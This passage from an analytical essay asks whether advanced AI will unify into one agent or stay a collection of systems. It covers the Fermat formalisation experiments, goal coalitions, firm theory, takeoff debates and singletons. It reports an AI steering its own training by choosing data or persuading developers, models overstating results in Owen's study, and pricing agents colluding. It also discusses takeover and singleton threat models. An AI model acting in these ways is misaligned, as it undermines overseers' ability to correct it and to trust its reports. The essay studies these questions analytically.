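1. An agent that found a statement too hard to prove directly split it into smaller statements.
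2. Prove2Me recorded how the smaller statements connected to the original one.
3. Any agent could ask the platform which unproved statements were ready to work on.
4. Lean checked each proof, which had a file of its own, so agents didn't have to edit the same text.
5. A plain-language description of each statement let other agents find it and use it again.

This is close to how Simon's watchmaker Hora worked. Each proved statement is a stable unit, and if an agent fails, the team loses only that agent's current piece. Lean's check confirms that each statement is proved, just as the click of the safe's dial confirms that the dial is set correctly.

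Later in the year, Anthropic tried a team of 1,000 agents without Prove2Me. It gave them 60 statements to prove, including the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved results from the earlier project. One agent led the team and divided up the problem, and the other 999 were helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Apart from these roles, they had to organise themselves.

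| | September project | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The later team was about nine times as fast. But it also had a newer model and started with a list of milestones and some of the proofs, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the speedup came from having more agents. Martin also mentions a hardware limit. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The 1,000 agents each had their own small virtual machine.

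Neither team had to discover the proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that it follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, not the more modern version that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been formalising by hand. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. The Fermat proof is good evidence that a team of agents can carry out a very large plan, but the Navier–Stokes result is better evidence that a team can find something new.

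The Fermat project also weakens one argument for specialists. Anthropic used a general-purpose model, even though mathematics has the precise rules that Belova and colleagues want to give small specialists. The specialised parts, Lean and Prove2Me, were tools that the model used.

### Whose goal the agents were pursuing

People gave the Fermat agents their common aim. Anthropic says its staff wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics, though they occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents. Proving that statement was the agents' goal throughout. They kept it in a shared record, along with the map of what remained to be proved, so no agent had to remember the whole project.

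The lead agent in the later experiment came closest to having a will for the whole team, because it decided what the 999 helpers worked on. But the software still had to send it 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going, and the project ended when the proof was complete. For 28.7 hours the team had all four kinds of unity (one shared record, one coordinator, one goal and one owner), but its goal was a task goal.

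These projects therefore count against the claim that very large intellectual jobs require a standing goal. They don't show that a collection of AI systems can succeed without a common aim, because no one has yet tried this on a large project. They also aren't examples of patchwork AGI, since every agent was a copy of a model that was already very general.

They also divided labour more than knowledge. All the agents in a team began with the same weights, and their knowledge differed only in what each had found during the run. In Hayek's economy, by contrast, the shipper and the factory manager know different things from the start and want different things. The blackboard experiments of Salemi and colleagues came closer by giving each helper its own files, but the helpers were still all answering the main agent's question. A closer test would be to give the chemistry archive, the genetic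 database and the hospital records to agents that work for rival companies, and see whether they still find the kidney drug.

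## Whether a collection of agents would merge into one

Suppose agents working for rival companies found the kidney drug together. Afterwards they could go back to competing, or cooperate ever more closely until they behaved like one agent with one purpose. The parts of a single AI system could also merge like this. If merging is the usual outcome, a superintelligence that began as a collection would still end up with a unified will. If every powerful system merged, the result would be a singleton, a single agency that makes decisions at the top level of the world and has no effective rival.

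### Why a creative mind might keep gaining goals

Some people expect the opposite, at least inside one mind. They think that a mind has to keep taking on new goals in order to keep learning. The alignment researcher TsviBT (2023), in *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme*, collected several versions of this argument in order to criticise it. A Leviathan, in this sense, is a coalition of agents that agrees on a contract and enforces it, and a cosmopolitan one keeps admitting new kinds of members. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise. Here the unstated premise is step 2:

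1. A highly capable mind has to be creative, which means gaining new understanding.
2. New understanding brings new goals.
3. A mind with one fixed goal would suppress new goals, and the understanding along with them.
4. So a highly capable mind doesn't have one fixed goal.

A system that wants to cure kidney disease may have to learn toxicology. The part that spots poisons might come to value safety for its own sake and oppose a risky trial. If the system suppressed that part, it could also lose its knowledge of poisons.

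In the bargain TsviBT describes, the existing goals admit the new one because they gain from it. The new goal shares what it understands and can use what the others understand. It must accept the same terms for every later goal, and the others will destroy it if it tries to take over. It agrees because the coalition is stronger than any one newcomer. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formal condition for when joining such a group is worthwhile: a member must expect to do at least as well under the group's pooled beliefs as under its own.

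Some people add that a powerful AI would keep humans around for their creativity. TsviBT thinks this doesn't follow, because an AI could find safer and more efficient trading partners.

### Ngo's coalitions

TsviBT tentatively includes the AI researcher Richard Ngo among those who hold a view like this. Ngo's essay *Coalitional agency* starts from the fact that goals depend on concepts. A medieval believer whose highest goal is to get to heaven may later conclude that there are no souls and no heaven. They could drop the goal or change it to something like avoiding torture while alive. They would have to keep working out what to do if God existed after all to leave the goal unchanged.

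An agent has a reason to revise its goals as it learns, but also a reason to protect them, because it probably won't achieve a goal it abandons. Ngo proposes treating the goals as small agents that bargain over how much to revise. A simple early goal could then keep its influence long after other goals had become more sophisticated, because it secured that influence at the start. Ngo compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against the benefits of central power.

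Ngo raises several objections to this picture. The goals would have to know enough about their situation to protect themselves, which is plausible for something as broad as a worldview but much less so for a minor habit. Training might change the goals without their consent, although an AI could influence its training by choosing the data or persuading its developers. Nothing outside the mind enforces the bargains, so a later version of the AI could break an earlier version's promises.

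Ngo tentatively answers the last objection by arguing that a version that breaks its predecessor's promises can't expect its successors to keep its own. Keeping a promise also takes a smaller share of a system's resources as the system grows. A promise that took up half of an early system's computing power would take up only 0.05% of that of a system a thousand times as large. This makes lasting coalitions possible, but a later version could still decide that one promise was a mistake and break it while keeping the others.

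The bargain may not produce a single utility function either. Suppose a coalition has £100 million and two goals, treating kidney patients and treating liver patients. If a pound helps equally many patients with either disease, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two goals will spend everything on the one with the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it won't care how the money is divided. The coalition could instead promise half to each goal and insist on that split. Ngo cites Scott Garrabrant, a co-inventor of the logical induction market, who argues that agents can reasonably violate the independence axiom for the sake of such bargains. Wentworth's pizza committee also lacked a single utility function, but because it violated completeness.

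### TsviBT's dilemma

TsviBT mainly objects that these arguments treat goals as little people. To bargain, a goal would have to make threats, keep track of agreements and understand why knowledge is useful. It would also have to be separate enough from the other goals to lose out to them. TsviBT thinks the argument is doubtful whether or not the new part of the mind is an agent with these abilities.

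If the new part is a full agent, it must have gained its understanding somehow, and an existing agent could do the same without giving up any control. This follows from what alignment researchers call the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that one agent can copy whatever works for another. TsviBT thinks the assumption is mostly true. If it weren't, some agents would be strong enough to make difficult discoveries but somehow unable to absorb what others had discovered.

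A deal might still use less computing time on a short project. Suppose learning toxicology would take half a year of the system's computing time, while a toxicology agent would demand a tenth of the computing time for as long as the project lasted. The deal would take 0.2 years of computing time on a two-year project, which makes it the better choice, but two years on a 20-year project, so there the system should learn toxicology itself. TsviBT's objection is therefore strongest for ambitious, long-lasting goals, which the argument for coalitions is mostly about.

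A new part that isn't an agent, such as a table of toxic doses, has no interests to bargain for, so the system can use it freely for its existing goals. Learning may still change what the system aims at. If it learned that the kidney disease was really three diseases, for instance, it would have to restate its goal. TsviBT suspects that such changes only resolve an ambiguity, and that the system is following a fixed higher-level preference about how to interpret its goals. Such a mind could have a unified will without a fixed list of concrete goals.

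TsviBT leaves open whether the argument could work for something between these two cases. The helper agents in today's AI teams may be an example, since they can plan and exchange work but have only task goals. But an agent that drops its goal when the task ends has little reason to demand a permanent share of control, so the bargaining argument doesn't fit it well either.

Even if the argument for coalitions fails, a fixed goal may be hard to keep. TsviBT argues in *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* that a highly capable mind keeps changing at a deep level, and that its goals, like everything else in it, last only if something makes them last.

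### Skulls, cells and software

Humans are our only example of general intelligence, and human societies get new ideas by adding people who have goals of their own. TsviBT attributes this to humans' fixed skull size. Nobody can grow a bigger brain to learn everyone else's subject, so the main way to get powerful new ideas is to make new people. Without this limit, a few people could rule everyone else without losing the benefits of creativity. AI has no such fixed size, since developers can give it more memory and processors.

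A commenter on TsviBT's later post replied that similar limits exist almost everywhere. If cells could grow indefinitely and stay efficient, there would be no multicellular organisms. If programs could do the same, an operating system would be one huge program instead of many packages. Enlarging a single mind usually brings diminishing returns, so at some point it becomes better to specialise and trade. Connections also use resources, which is a reason to keep related computations close together.

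The comparison with cells is weaker than it looks because cells and computers face different limits. A cell takes in nutrients through its surface, and doubling its width multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four. Computers are limited by other things, such as the time signals take to travel. More importantly, the reply explains why a large mind would have parts, but not why those parts would have goals. The packages in an operating system have no goals, and neither do the organs in a body. TsviBT complains that explaining an agent by the smaller agents inside it is like explaining how a car moves by saying that each wheel contains a smaller car.

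A superintelligent mind would therefore probably have specialised parts, but we have much less reason to expect each part to have its own will.

### When a group is an agent

Systems that belong to different owners start with different goals, so to merge they would have to acquire a common one. In List and Pettit's theory, a group agent can have goals that differ from those of its members, which implies that this can happen. Genewein and colleagues suggest that fully automated corporations could be group agents.

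A drug company can be a group agent even if nobody who works there cares about its goal. The chemist may want to publish papers, the manager a promotion, and the shareholders dividends, but the company keeps looking for a kidney drug. If a trial fails, it plans another, and if the chemist leaves, it hires a replacement. The goal persists in the company's budget, contracts and procedures. Those procedures also have to prevent contradictions like the discursive dilemma.

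*Hierarchical Agency* calls the lack of a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents a critical gap in alignment research. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose counting a group as an agent if treating it as one successfully predicts what it will do, including after someone changes its circumstances. The group doesn't need a leader or shared objectives. For example, some AI systems consist of a critic, which tries to predict rewards, and an actor, which tries to get high scores from the critic. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, in a simple case, the two together behave exactly like one agent that does.

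They also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each citizen benefited from some pollution by their own country and suffered from the world's total pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict how much each country would then pollute. One set of predictions treated each country as a single agent with its own utility function, and the other assumed that its pollution would stay the same.

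| How each country decides | Error if each country is one agent | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what is best for its citizens overall | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Take the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Let a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents reduced the error by 95.0% under the first rule and by 88.6% under median voting, but increased it by 9.3% when a random citizen decided. The large reduction under the first rule was guaranteed, because the citizens' utilities add up to a utility function of the same form. When a random citizen decided, no model could predict who would be chosen, so the error was bound to be high. Median voting is more informative because it had no such guarantee, and the countries still behaved much like single agents although their citizens disagreed.

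### Why firms replace markets

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. He answered that markets are costly to use, because people have to find out prices and negotiate and enforce contracts. A firm replaces some of these transactions with a manager's instructions. But management has costs too, so a firm stops growing when organising one more activity in-house would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

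Suppose a drug company needs 20 services. Buying one from another firm costs £10,000 in contracts and checks, in addition to the price of the work. Managing services inside the company becomes harder as their number grows, so the first costs £1,000 to manage, the second £2,000, and so on.

| | Cost of buying a service | Cost of managing the *n*th service | Services inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
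| Before AI | £10,000 | £1,000 × *n* | 10 |
| AI makes contracts cheaper | £3,000 | £1,000 × *n* | 3 |
| AI makes management cheaper too | £3,000 | £100 × *n* | 20 |

AI could therefore make firms smaller or larger, depending on which cost falls more. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that if AI agents make markets cheaper to use, the most efficient firm size may shrink. But it predicts that some activities will stay together, such as those that depend on shared records or a database that would be expensive to replace.

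*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies Coase's reasoning inside a single AI system. It recommends dividing the system into modules that compete for resources, with the parts of each module sharing objectives. With too many modules, running the competition would use more resources than the resulting information was worth. The problem of where to draw boundaries may therefore be the same in a single mind as in an economy.

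### What would push AI systems together or keep them apart

Several features of AI favour merging. Copies of one base model share skills and habits, and can exchange far more information than people can. A company can also copy a successful system and stop buying that service from outside. Genewein and colleagues note that the specialists in today's AI teams are often one general model with different prompts, and that the teams gain mostly from working in parallel. Such a team would lose little specialised knowledge by merging.

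Other features favour separation. A hospital may hold records it can't legally share. A system trained for one job may do it better or more cheaply than a general one. Rival owners want different things from their systems, and each can change its own system's instructions. Governments can block mergers between companies. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that a firm has to consider who will defend an AI's output as well as who can produce it most cheaply. Someone has to answer to the regulator if the kidney drug harms patients, even if every company in the industry used the same outside model for the analysis.

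The technical barriers will probably weaken as AI improves. For example, a copy of a model could analyse the hospital's records on site and send out only its conclusions, and a general model could learn the specialist's job. Ownership and law could last longer as barriers, as long as people can still enforce them, because faster communication doesn't settle a dispute between two companies that want the same patent. This could change if people were no longer involved. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will consist only of AI agents, where agents are faster or cheaper than people.

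AI systems may also be able to get many of the benefits of merging without merging. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, discuss agents that can read each other's code before they act. Suppose two drug companies each earn £3 million if both share their data and £1 million if neither does. If only one shares, it earns nothing and the other earns £4 million. If neither can see the other's code, each does better by withholding its data, whatever the other does. But if they can, both could use a program that shares data only if the other company's program is identical, and each would earn £3 million. If one company changed its program to withhold data, it would earn only £1 million, because the other's program would then withhold data too.

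Each program still serves only its own company, so the technique could make merging less necessary. But it could also help agents merge, because it could make it much easier to enforce the contracts that Wentworth and Lorell expect to turn a committee into a single agent.

### Telling a common goal from a central coordinator

A group can have a central coordinator without sharing a goal. For example, a taxi app assigns journeys to drivers who each want the best fares for themselves. A group can also share a goal without a coordinator, as a school of fish does when avoiding a predator. Coase's theory is about coordination, so even if AI made one enormous firm efficient, the systems inside it might still have different goals.

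Watching a group work smoothly doesn't reveal which of the two it has. Experiments that change something would be more informative:

| Change | If there is only a coordinator | If the goals have merged |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component that assigns the work | The work stops or becomes disorganised | The members keep working towards the same result |
| Offer one member a gain that costs the group more | It accepts, unless the coordinator stops it | It refuses |
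| Tell one member to work against the group | It changes sides | It refuses, or the others work around it |

Pricing software shows why such experiments are necessary. Hadfield and Koh report that independent AI agents have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, and cite evidence of something similar among German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. The prices alone don't show that the sellers have become one agent, because each program could still be maximising its own firm's profit, in which case it would undercut the others as soon as that became more profitable.

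The experiments would also have to continue after the job ended, because a team with a shared task goal, like the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, could pass all three while it was working. It would be stronger evidence of a merger if agents from rival companies kept working on a joint project after their owners told them to stop.

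## What each view implies for the speed of takeoff

AI systems that never merge could still improve very quickly, and one of them could still leave the others far behind. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasts of takeoff often confuse how fast the world's total AI capability will grow with whether one project will pull far ahead of the rest. Either can happen without the other. The Industrial Revolution sped up growth in much of the world, but Britain, where it started, didn't come to dominate every industry. The United States was briefly the only country with nuclear weapons, which gave it a decisive military advantage but did little for economic growth.

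Hanson and Yudkowsky had the best-known argument about these questions in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate, a summary by the AI safety writer Kaj Sotala, and Yudkowsky's technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". In the debate, "foom" means an AI suddenly becoming far more capable.

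### The company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can all help improve one another. It keeps most of the improvements to itself and plans to carry on until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The real example Hanson knew that came closest to a self-improving AI was Douglas Engelbart's project. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that a good tool takes thousands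 of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones. He saw no reason why this would not also apply to a self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. A 50% improvement to something that accounts for 5% of a team's performance makes the team only 2.5% better. If it accounts for half, the team gets 25% better, which is much more likely to lead to further improvements. Copying and pasting saves a writer some typing, but most of the work of writing happens in the brain, which Engelbart couldn't upgrade. An AI that improved its own thinking would improve the part that matters most.

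The same arithmetic (a relative of Amdahl's law) applies to a project's dependence on outsiders. A project that produces only 1% of the progress it uses speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5% when it becomes 50% more productive. To get far ahead of the rest of the world, it has to do most of the relevant work itself. A company with thousands of specialised systems could meet this condition, so it doesn't require a single agent.

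### Why Yudkowsky expects a sudden, local jump

Yudkowsky's main argument is about feedback. Someone who spends the interest on a bond every year gets richer in a straight line, while someone who reinvests it gets richer exponentially. Science has so far lacked an important kind of reinvestment, because no discovery has improved the design of the human brain, which came from natural selection. An AI that did AI research could use its discoveries to improve the abilities that produced them.

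Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a pile of uranium. The reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one other to split, and grows if it causes more than one. He therefore expects a self-improving AI to "either flatline or blow up", since only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would produce progress at a pace people could follow. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, is an early example of flatlining. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules, but after a while it found no more useful changes.

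This argument is strongest for an AI that works alone. If people and AI systems do research together, the pace also depends on budgets, chip factories and people, so a moderate speed would be less of a coincidence. Genewein and colleagues consider all the possibilities open, from improvement that tapers off quickly to growth whose rate keeps rising.

Yudkowsky also thinks that human civilisation is easier to beat than it looks. Seven billion people, each with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and about 100 signals a second, perform very roughly 10²⁶ operations a second. But in section 3.5 of "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", he argues that very little of this goes into any one scientific problem:

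- People exchange ideas mostly through speech, so every listener has to rebuild the speaker's thought.
- Each scientist spends many years learning what others already know, whereas a computer could simply copy a trained mind.
- Scientists sleep, and they spend much of their working time on other things.
- Bureaucracies discard good ideas and put able people to work on unimportant problems.
- Most people aren't scientists or engineers at all.

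Suppose that one person in 1,000 is a researcher, and that one researcher in 100 works on the problems that matter for better AI and spends a quarter of the week on them. Seven billion people then provide the equivalent of 17,500 working around the clock. The human computing power that goes into improving AI is therefore 400,000 times smaller than the total, before counting what people lose by communicating through speech and each having to learn the same things.

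A 1999 chess game illustrates the losses. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Most of his opponents were not masters. Yudkowsky argues that AIs in their position could have copied the best player's skill to everyone else.

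This is a good reason to expect AI to outperform human institutions, but a much weaker reason to expect one AI to outperform many, because a collection of AIs could avoid most of the same waste. Copies of one model start with the same skills, and the 1,000 agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem shared a database. Yudkowsky's case for a *local* jump therefore depends on whether AIs in different projects can share their improvements.

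### Why Hanson expects AIs to improve together

Hanson distinguishes a mind's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the huge number of small things it has learned, including facts, routines and habits of attention). He compares minds to cities. New York has badly placed roads and subways, but few people would leave for a better-planned city, because most of New York's value comes from what is already there. If minds are similar, an AI project can't get far ahead through one clever design. It needs a vast amount of content, and a community that shares content can collect it faster than any member could alone.

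In "Shared AI Wins", one of the 2008 posts, Hanson adds that a new technology usually starts out in many incompatible forms and then settles on a few standards. After that, firms can easily use each other's improvements, and those with unusual designs fall behind. Yudkowsky thought that AIs would find such sharing difficult. If two AIs each saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it and think about apples in a private language from then on. An improvement to one AI's code wouldn't fit another's either, so only the first AI would benefit.

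Hanson also argues from history that the winners' advantage has shrunk with each big transition. At most a few thousand early humans became the ancestors of everyone alive. When farming spread, invading farmers accounted for only about 20% to 50% of the later population in places such as Europe, because the locals learned to farm too. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and about 4% when Hanson was writing. Counting emigrants' descendants, he estimates that starting the Industrial Revolution raised Western Europe's share by a factor of less than 2.5. He attributes the trend mainly to information leaking more easily.

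Counting descendants understates what the leaders gained. Hanson accepts that Western Europe gained more in wealth, and its states ruled much of the world for a time, though most people lived elsewhere. Three transitions are also a very small sample for predicting a fourth. But the mechanism is plausible, since a follower who can copy an invention doesn't have to be replaced by the inventor.

Hanson's list of 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead does not include whether a competitor has a single will. The gap widens if early wins make later ones easier, or if success depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows if information leaks, if competitors share standards or need one another's products, or if governments limit the winner. Yudkowsky agreed with the list, though he gave most weight to how quickly a competitor's output improves its own abilities.

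### How their predictions turned out

In 2023 a reader of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky scored the predictions that events had tested, and put Hanson slightly ahead. But Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss Cyc, Lenat's attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, while Hanson had thought it promising. Hanson had also thought it slightly more likely that computer copies of human brains would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, and by 2023 those other kinds were clearly closer.

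Hanson predicted more accurately how AI would develop. Researchers had largely settled on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it could help with language, images and speech. Progress had also required enormous computing power, whereas Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996.

Other predictions were hard to score. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of DeepMind's Go program, reached superhuman strength without studying any human games, which supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of accumulated human knowledge. But language models learn from much of what people have written. Yet they also do many jobs with one fairly simple design, which several readers thought was closer to what Yudkowsky had expected.

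The sharpest disagreement was over whether models can exchange what they have learned. The scorer thought this had proved fairly easy. Developers can adapt a language model to handle images, for example, and can sometimes combine two image models by averaging their weights. Critics replied that averaging usually works only if the two models began as the same model and shared their early training, and that companies mostly train new models without reusing old ones. Others pointed out that developers were already transferring GPT-4's abilities to smaller models by training them on its output.

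Yudkowsky was largely right that separately trained models can't simply swap their internal concepts, but knowledge can still leak through what the models write. Engineers also spread it when they change jobs or publish their methods. A company can partly stop these leaks by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income from selling it.

### A toy model of a lead

A simple model shows how much depends on leaks and on how strongly progress feeds on itself. Suppose two AI projects start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1, so the leader is 10% ahead. If each grows in proportion to its capability, the leader doubles whenever the follower does, and the lead stays at 10% however fast both grow.

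Now suppose that growth is proportional to the *square* of capability, so a project that is twice as capable improves four times as fast. Each project's capability is then

capability = starting value ÷ (1 − starting value × time)

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

By time 0.9, the 10% lead has grown to elevenfold. Under the formula, the leader's capability becomes infinite at time 0.91, which can't happen. Genewein and colleagues point out that shortages and other frictions normally slow this kind of growth long before then, but the lead could become very large first.

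Returns can also diminish. If growth is proportional to the square root of capability, the leader is only 1.6% ahead at time 10, when the follower has reached a capability of 36.

In all three cases the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader. With squared growth, the delay is 0.09 units of time, or eleven months if one unit is ten years. The delay is the same whether the leader is 10% more capable than the follower or 11 times as capable, but the leader can do far more in that time in the second case.

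Now suppose the leader's progress leaks to the follower, for example because the follower trains on the leader's outputs. Growth is still squared, but the follower also gains part of the difference between the leader's rate of improvement and its own. The leader still reaches 110 at time 0.9.

| Share of the difference that leaks | Follower at time 0.9 | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 11 |
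| 25% | 65 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 102 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 109.9 | 1.001 |

Even a 25% leak prevents most of the gap between the leader and the follower. With these starting values, the leader's percentage advantage shrinks whenever the follower gets more than about 48% of the difference. Total capability still grows explosively, so takeoff is fast, but nobody pulls far ahead.

The model doesn't include a single will, but having one could affect both returns and leaks. An agent that can redesign all its parts together might get more from each discovery than separate systems that have to stay compatible. It might also keep its discoveries secret, but a secretive company could do that equally well with a thousand specialised services, and a single agent that anyone could download would leak almost everything. The size of a lead may therefore depend more on having one owner than on having one set of goals.

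### Fast improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler thinks many specialised systems could produce a fast takeoff. He argues in his 2019 report that automating AI research is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. AI services that do development work would produce better services, which would then help develop the next ones. This recursive improvement would not need a self-modifying agent.

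Gwern would object that people slow this process down if they have to approve every step. Drexler answers that people can guide and monitor research from outside the main loop, setting its aims and inspecting its products without approving each of 10,000 experiments. He distinguishes basic research, where this oversight might be enough, from applications that act on the world, which raise other concerns.

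Drexler therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that improvement could be recursive and fast, but not that it has to happen inside an agent. The AI services he describes could belong to thousands of firms, as Hanson expects, or to one firm, which could then get far ahead of the others even if its systems had no single will.

Genewein and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could improve AI. Systems could write better code or design better chips. They could produce proofs, tools and other data for later systems to use or learn from. Specialised agents could also cooperate to do the same work with fewer resources, and the group could use the freed resources to add members and specialise further. Human societies grew more capable partly in this way. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he'd had to spend his days growing food, even with every physics book at hand.

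If a group of 100 agents specialises and saves 10% of its computing power, it can use the savings to run 111 agents. If the larger group can save another 10% by specialising further, it can run 123, and if every round saves 10%, the group can grow without limit. But if each round saves only half the percentage of the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the group stops growing at about 123 agents. Gains from cooperation can therefore lead to further gains, but only while there are worthwhile ways to divide the work further. Genewein and colleagues leave open how important this kind of improvement will be, since the agents in today's teams are often copies of one general model.

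A patchwork of agents could also improve suddenly if it got a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues add that the cost of connecting agents affects the timing. Firms may become less productive at first while they reorganise, but if common standards made connecting agents almost free, the network could grow very quickly.

If the inventor of the better orchestrator published it, the whole network's capability would jump at once. If one company kept it secret, that company would gain a lead, but it would still rely on other firms' agents, and those firms could raise their prices or refuse to work with it. Hanson expects leads to stay small partly because of this dependence.

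### AI research by AI in 2026

AI systems now do some of the work that could drive a takeoff. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, by itself after a rather vague prompt. It also reports Anthropic said in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened. By Anthropic's account, Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes in approach, and people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction.

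*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of one research skill, which is choosing experiments and learning from them. Each model works on one of eight open-ended AI research problems. It designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is the same for every model. The model can use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or 120 hours of real time. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts.

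Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, reaching the same score with about 43% of the computing. This figure is uncertain because there were only eight problems, and plausible values range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

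Such gains matter because experiments are a bottleneck in AI research. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that because most laboratories close at night, researchers' thinking probably holds them up more than their equipment does. He contrasted them with astronomy, where every minute of telescope time is booked. Much AI research now has to wait for expensive chips, as astronomers wait for telescopes, so a model that needs half as many experiments can be as valuable as a second data centre.

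But *TasteVal* shows no such acceleration in the models' final scores, which have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can hold if extra experiments bring diminishing returns, because a model could then match the experts with far less compute and still finish only slightly ahead of them when it uses its whole budget. In terms of the toy model, only the efficiency figures suggest that progress is feeding on itself more strongly.

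*TasteVal* also gives the model a problem to work on, and models do much worse when they have to come up with a new idea themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% as much improvement as the human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. Owen concludes that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

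Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a similar weakness. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions, but their specific approaches matched the published work poorly. An unusual proposal could still be a good one, so a poor match with human research is weaker evidence than a failed experiment.

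These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. AI research may also get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, AI systems will have to become much better at it just to maintain the current pace.

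No company has yet pulled far ahead. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the record among models that don't reason at length before answering changed hands four times in 2024, moving between OpenAI and Anthropic before passing to Google DeepMind. Each new record was less than three points above the last, on a scale where GPT-4 scored 126. Hanson's view predicts this, since ideas leak and rivals use similar designs. But in the toy model the follower's delay is the same whether the leader is 10% ahead or 11 times as capable, so close races now don't rule out a large lead later.

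## What each view implies for risk

A large lead in AI becomes dangerous if whoever holds it can do what they like to everyone else. This is the main fear of people who expect a single superintelligent agent. Those who expect many systems tend to fear it less, but many systems together can also do serious harm, including harm that none of them is aiming at.

### What a singleton is

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom describes a singleton as having a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Even a moral code could be one, if its followers had to favour each other and nearly everyone found it worthwhile to adopt it.

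Bostrom says that a singleton might include a huge variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that no country dares to leave even though every country would like it to end.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually and could be good, bad or neutral. If one country ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and its reformers can point to places that do better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

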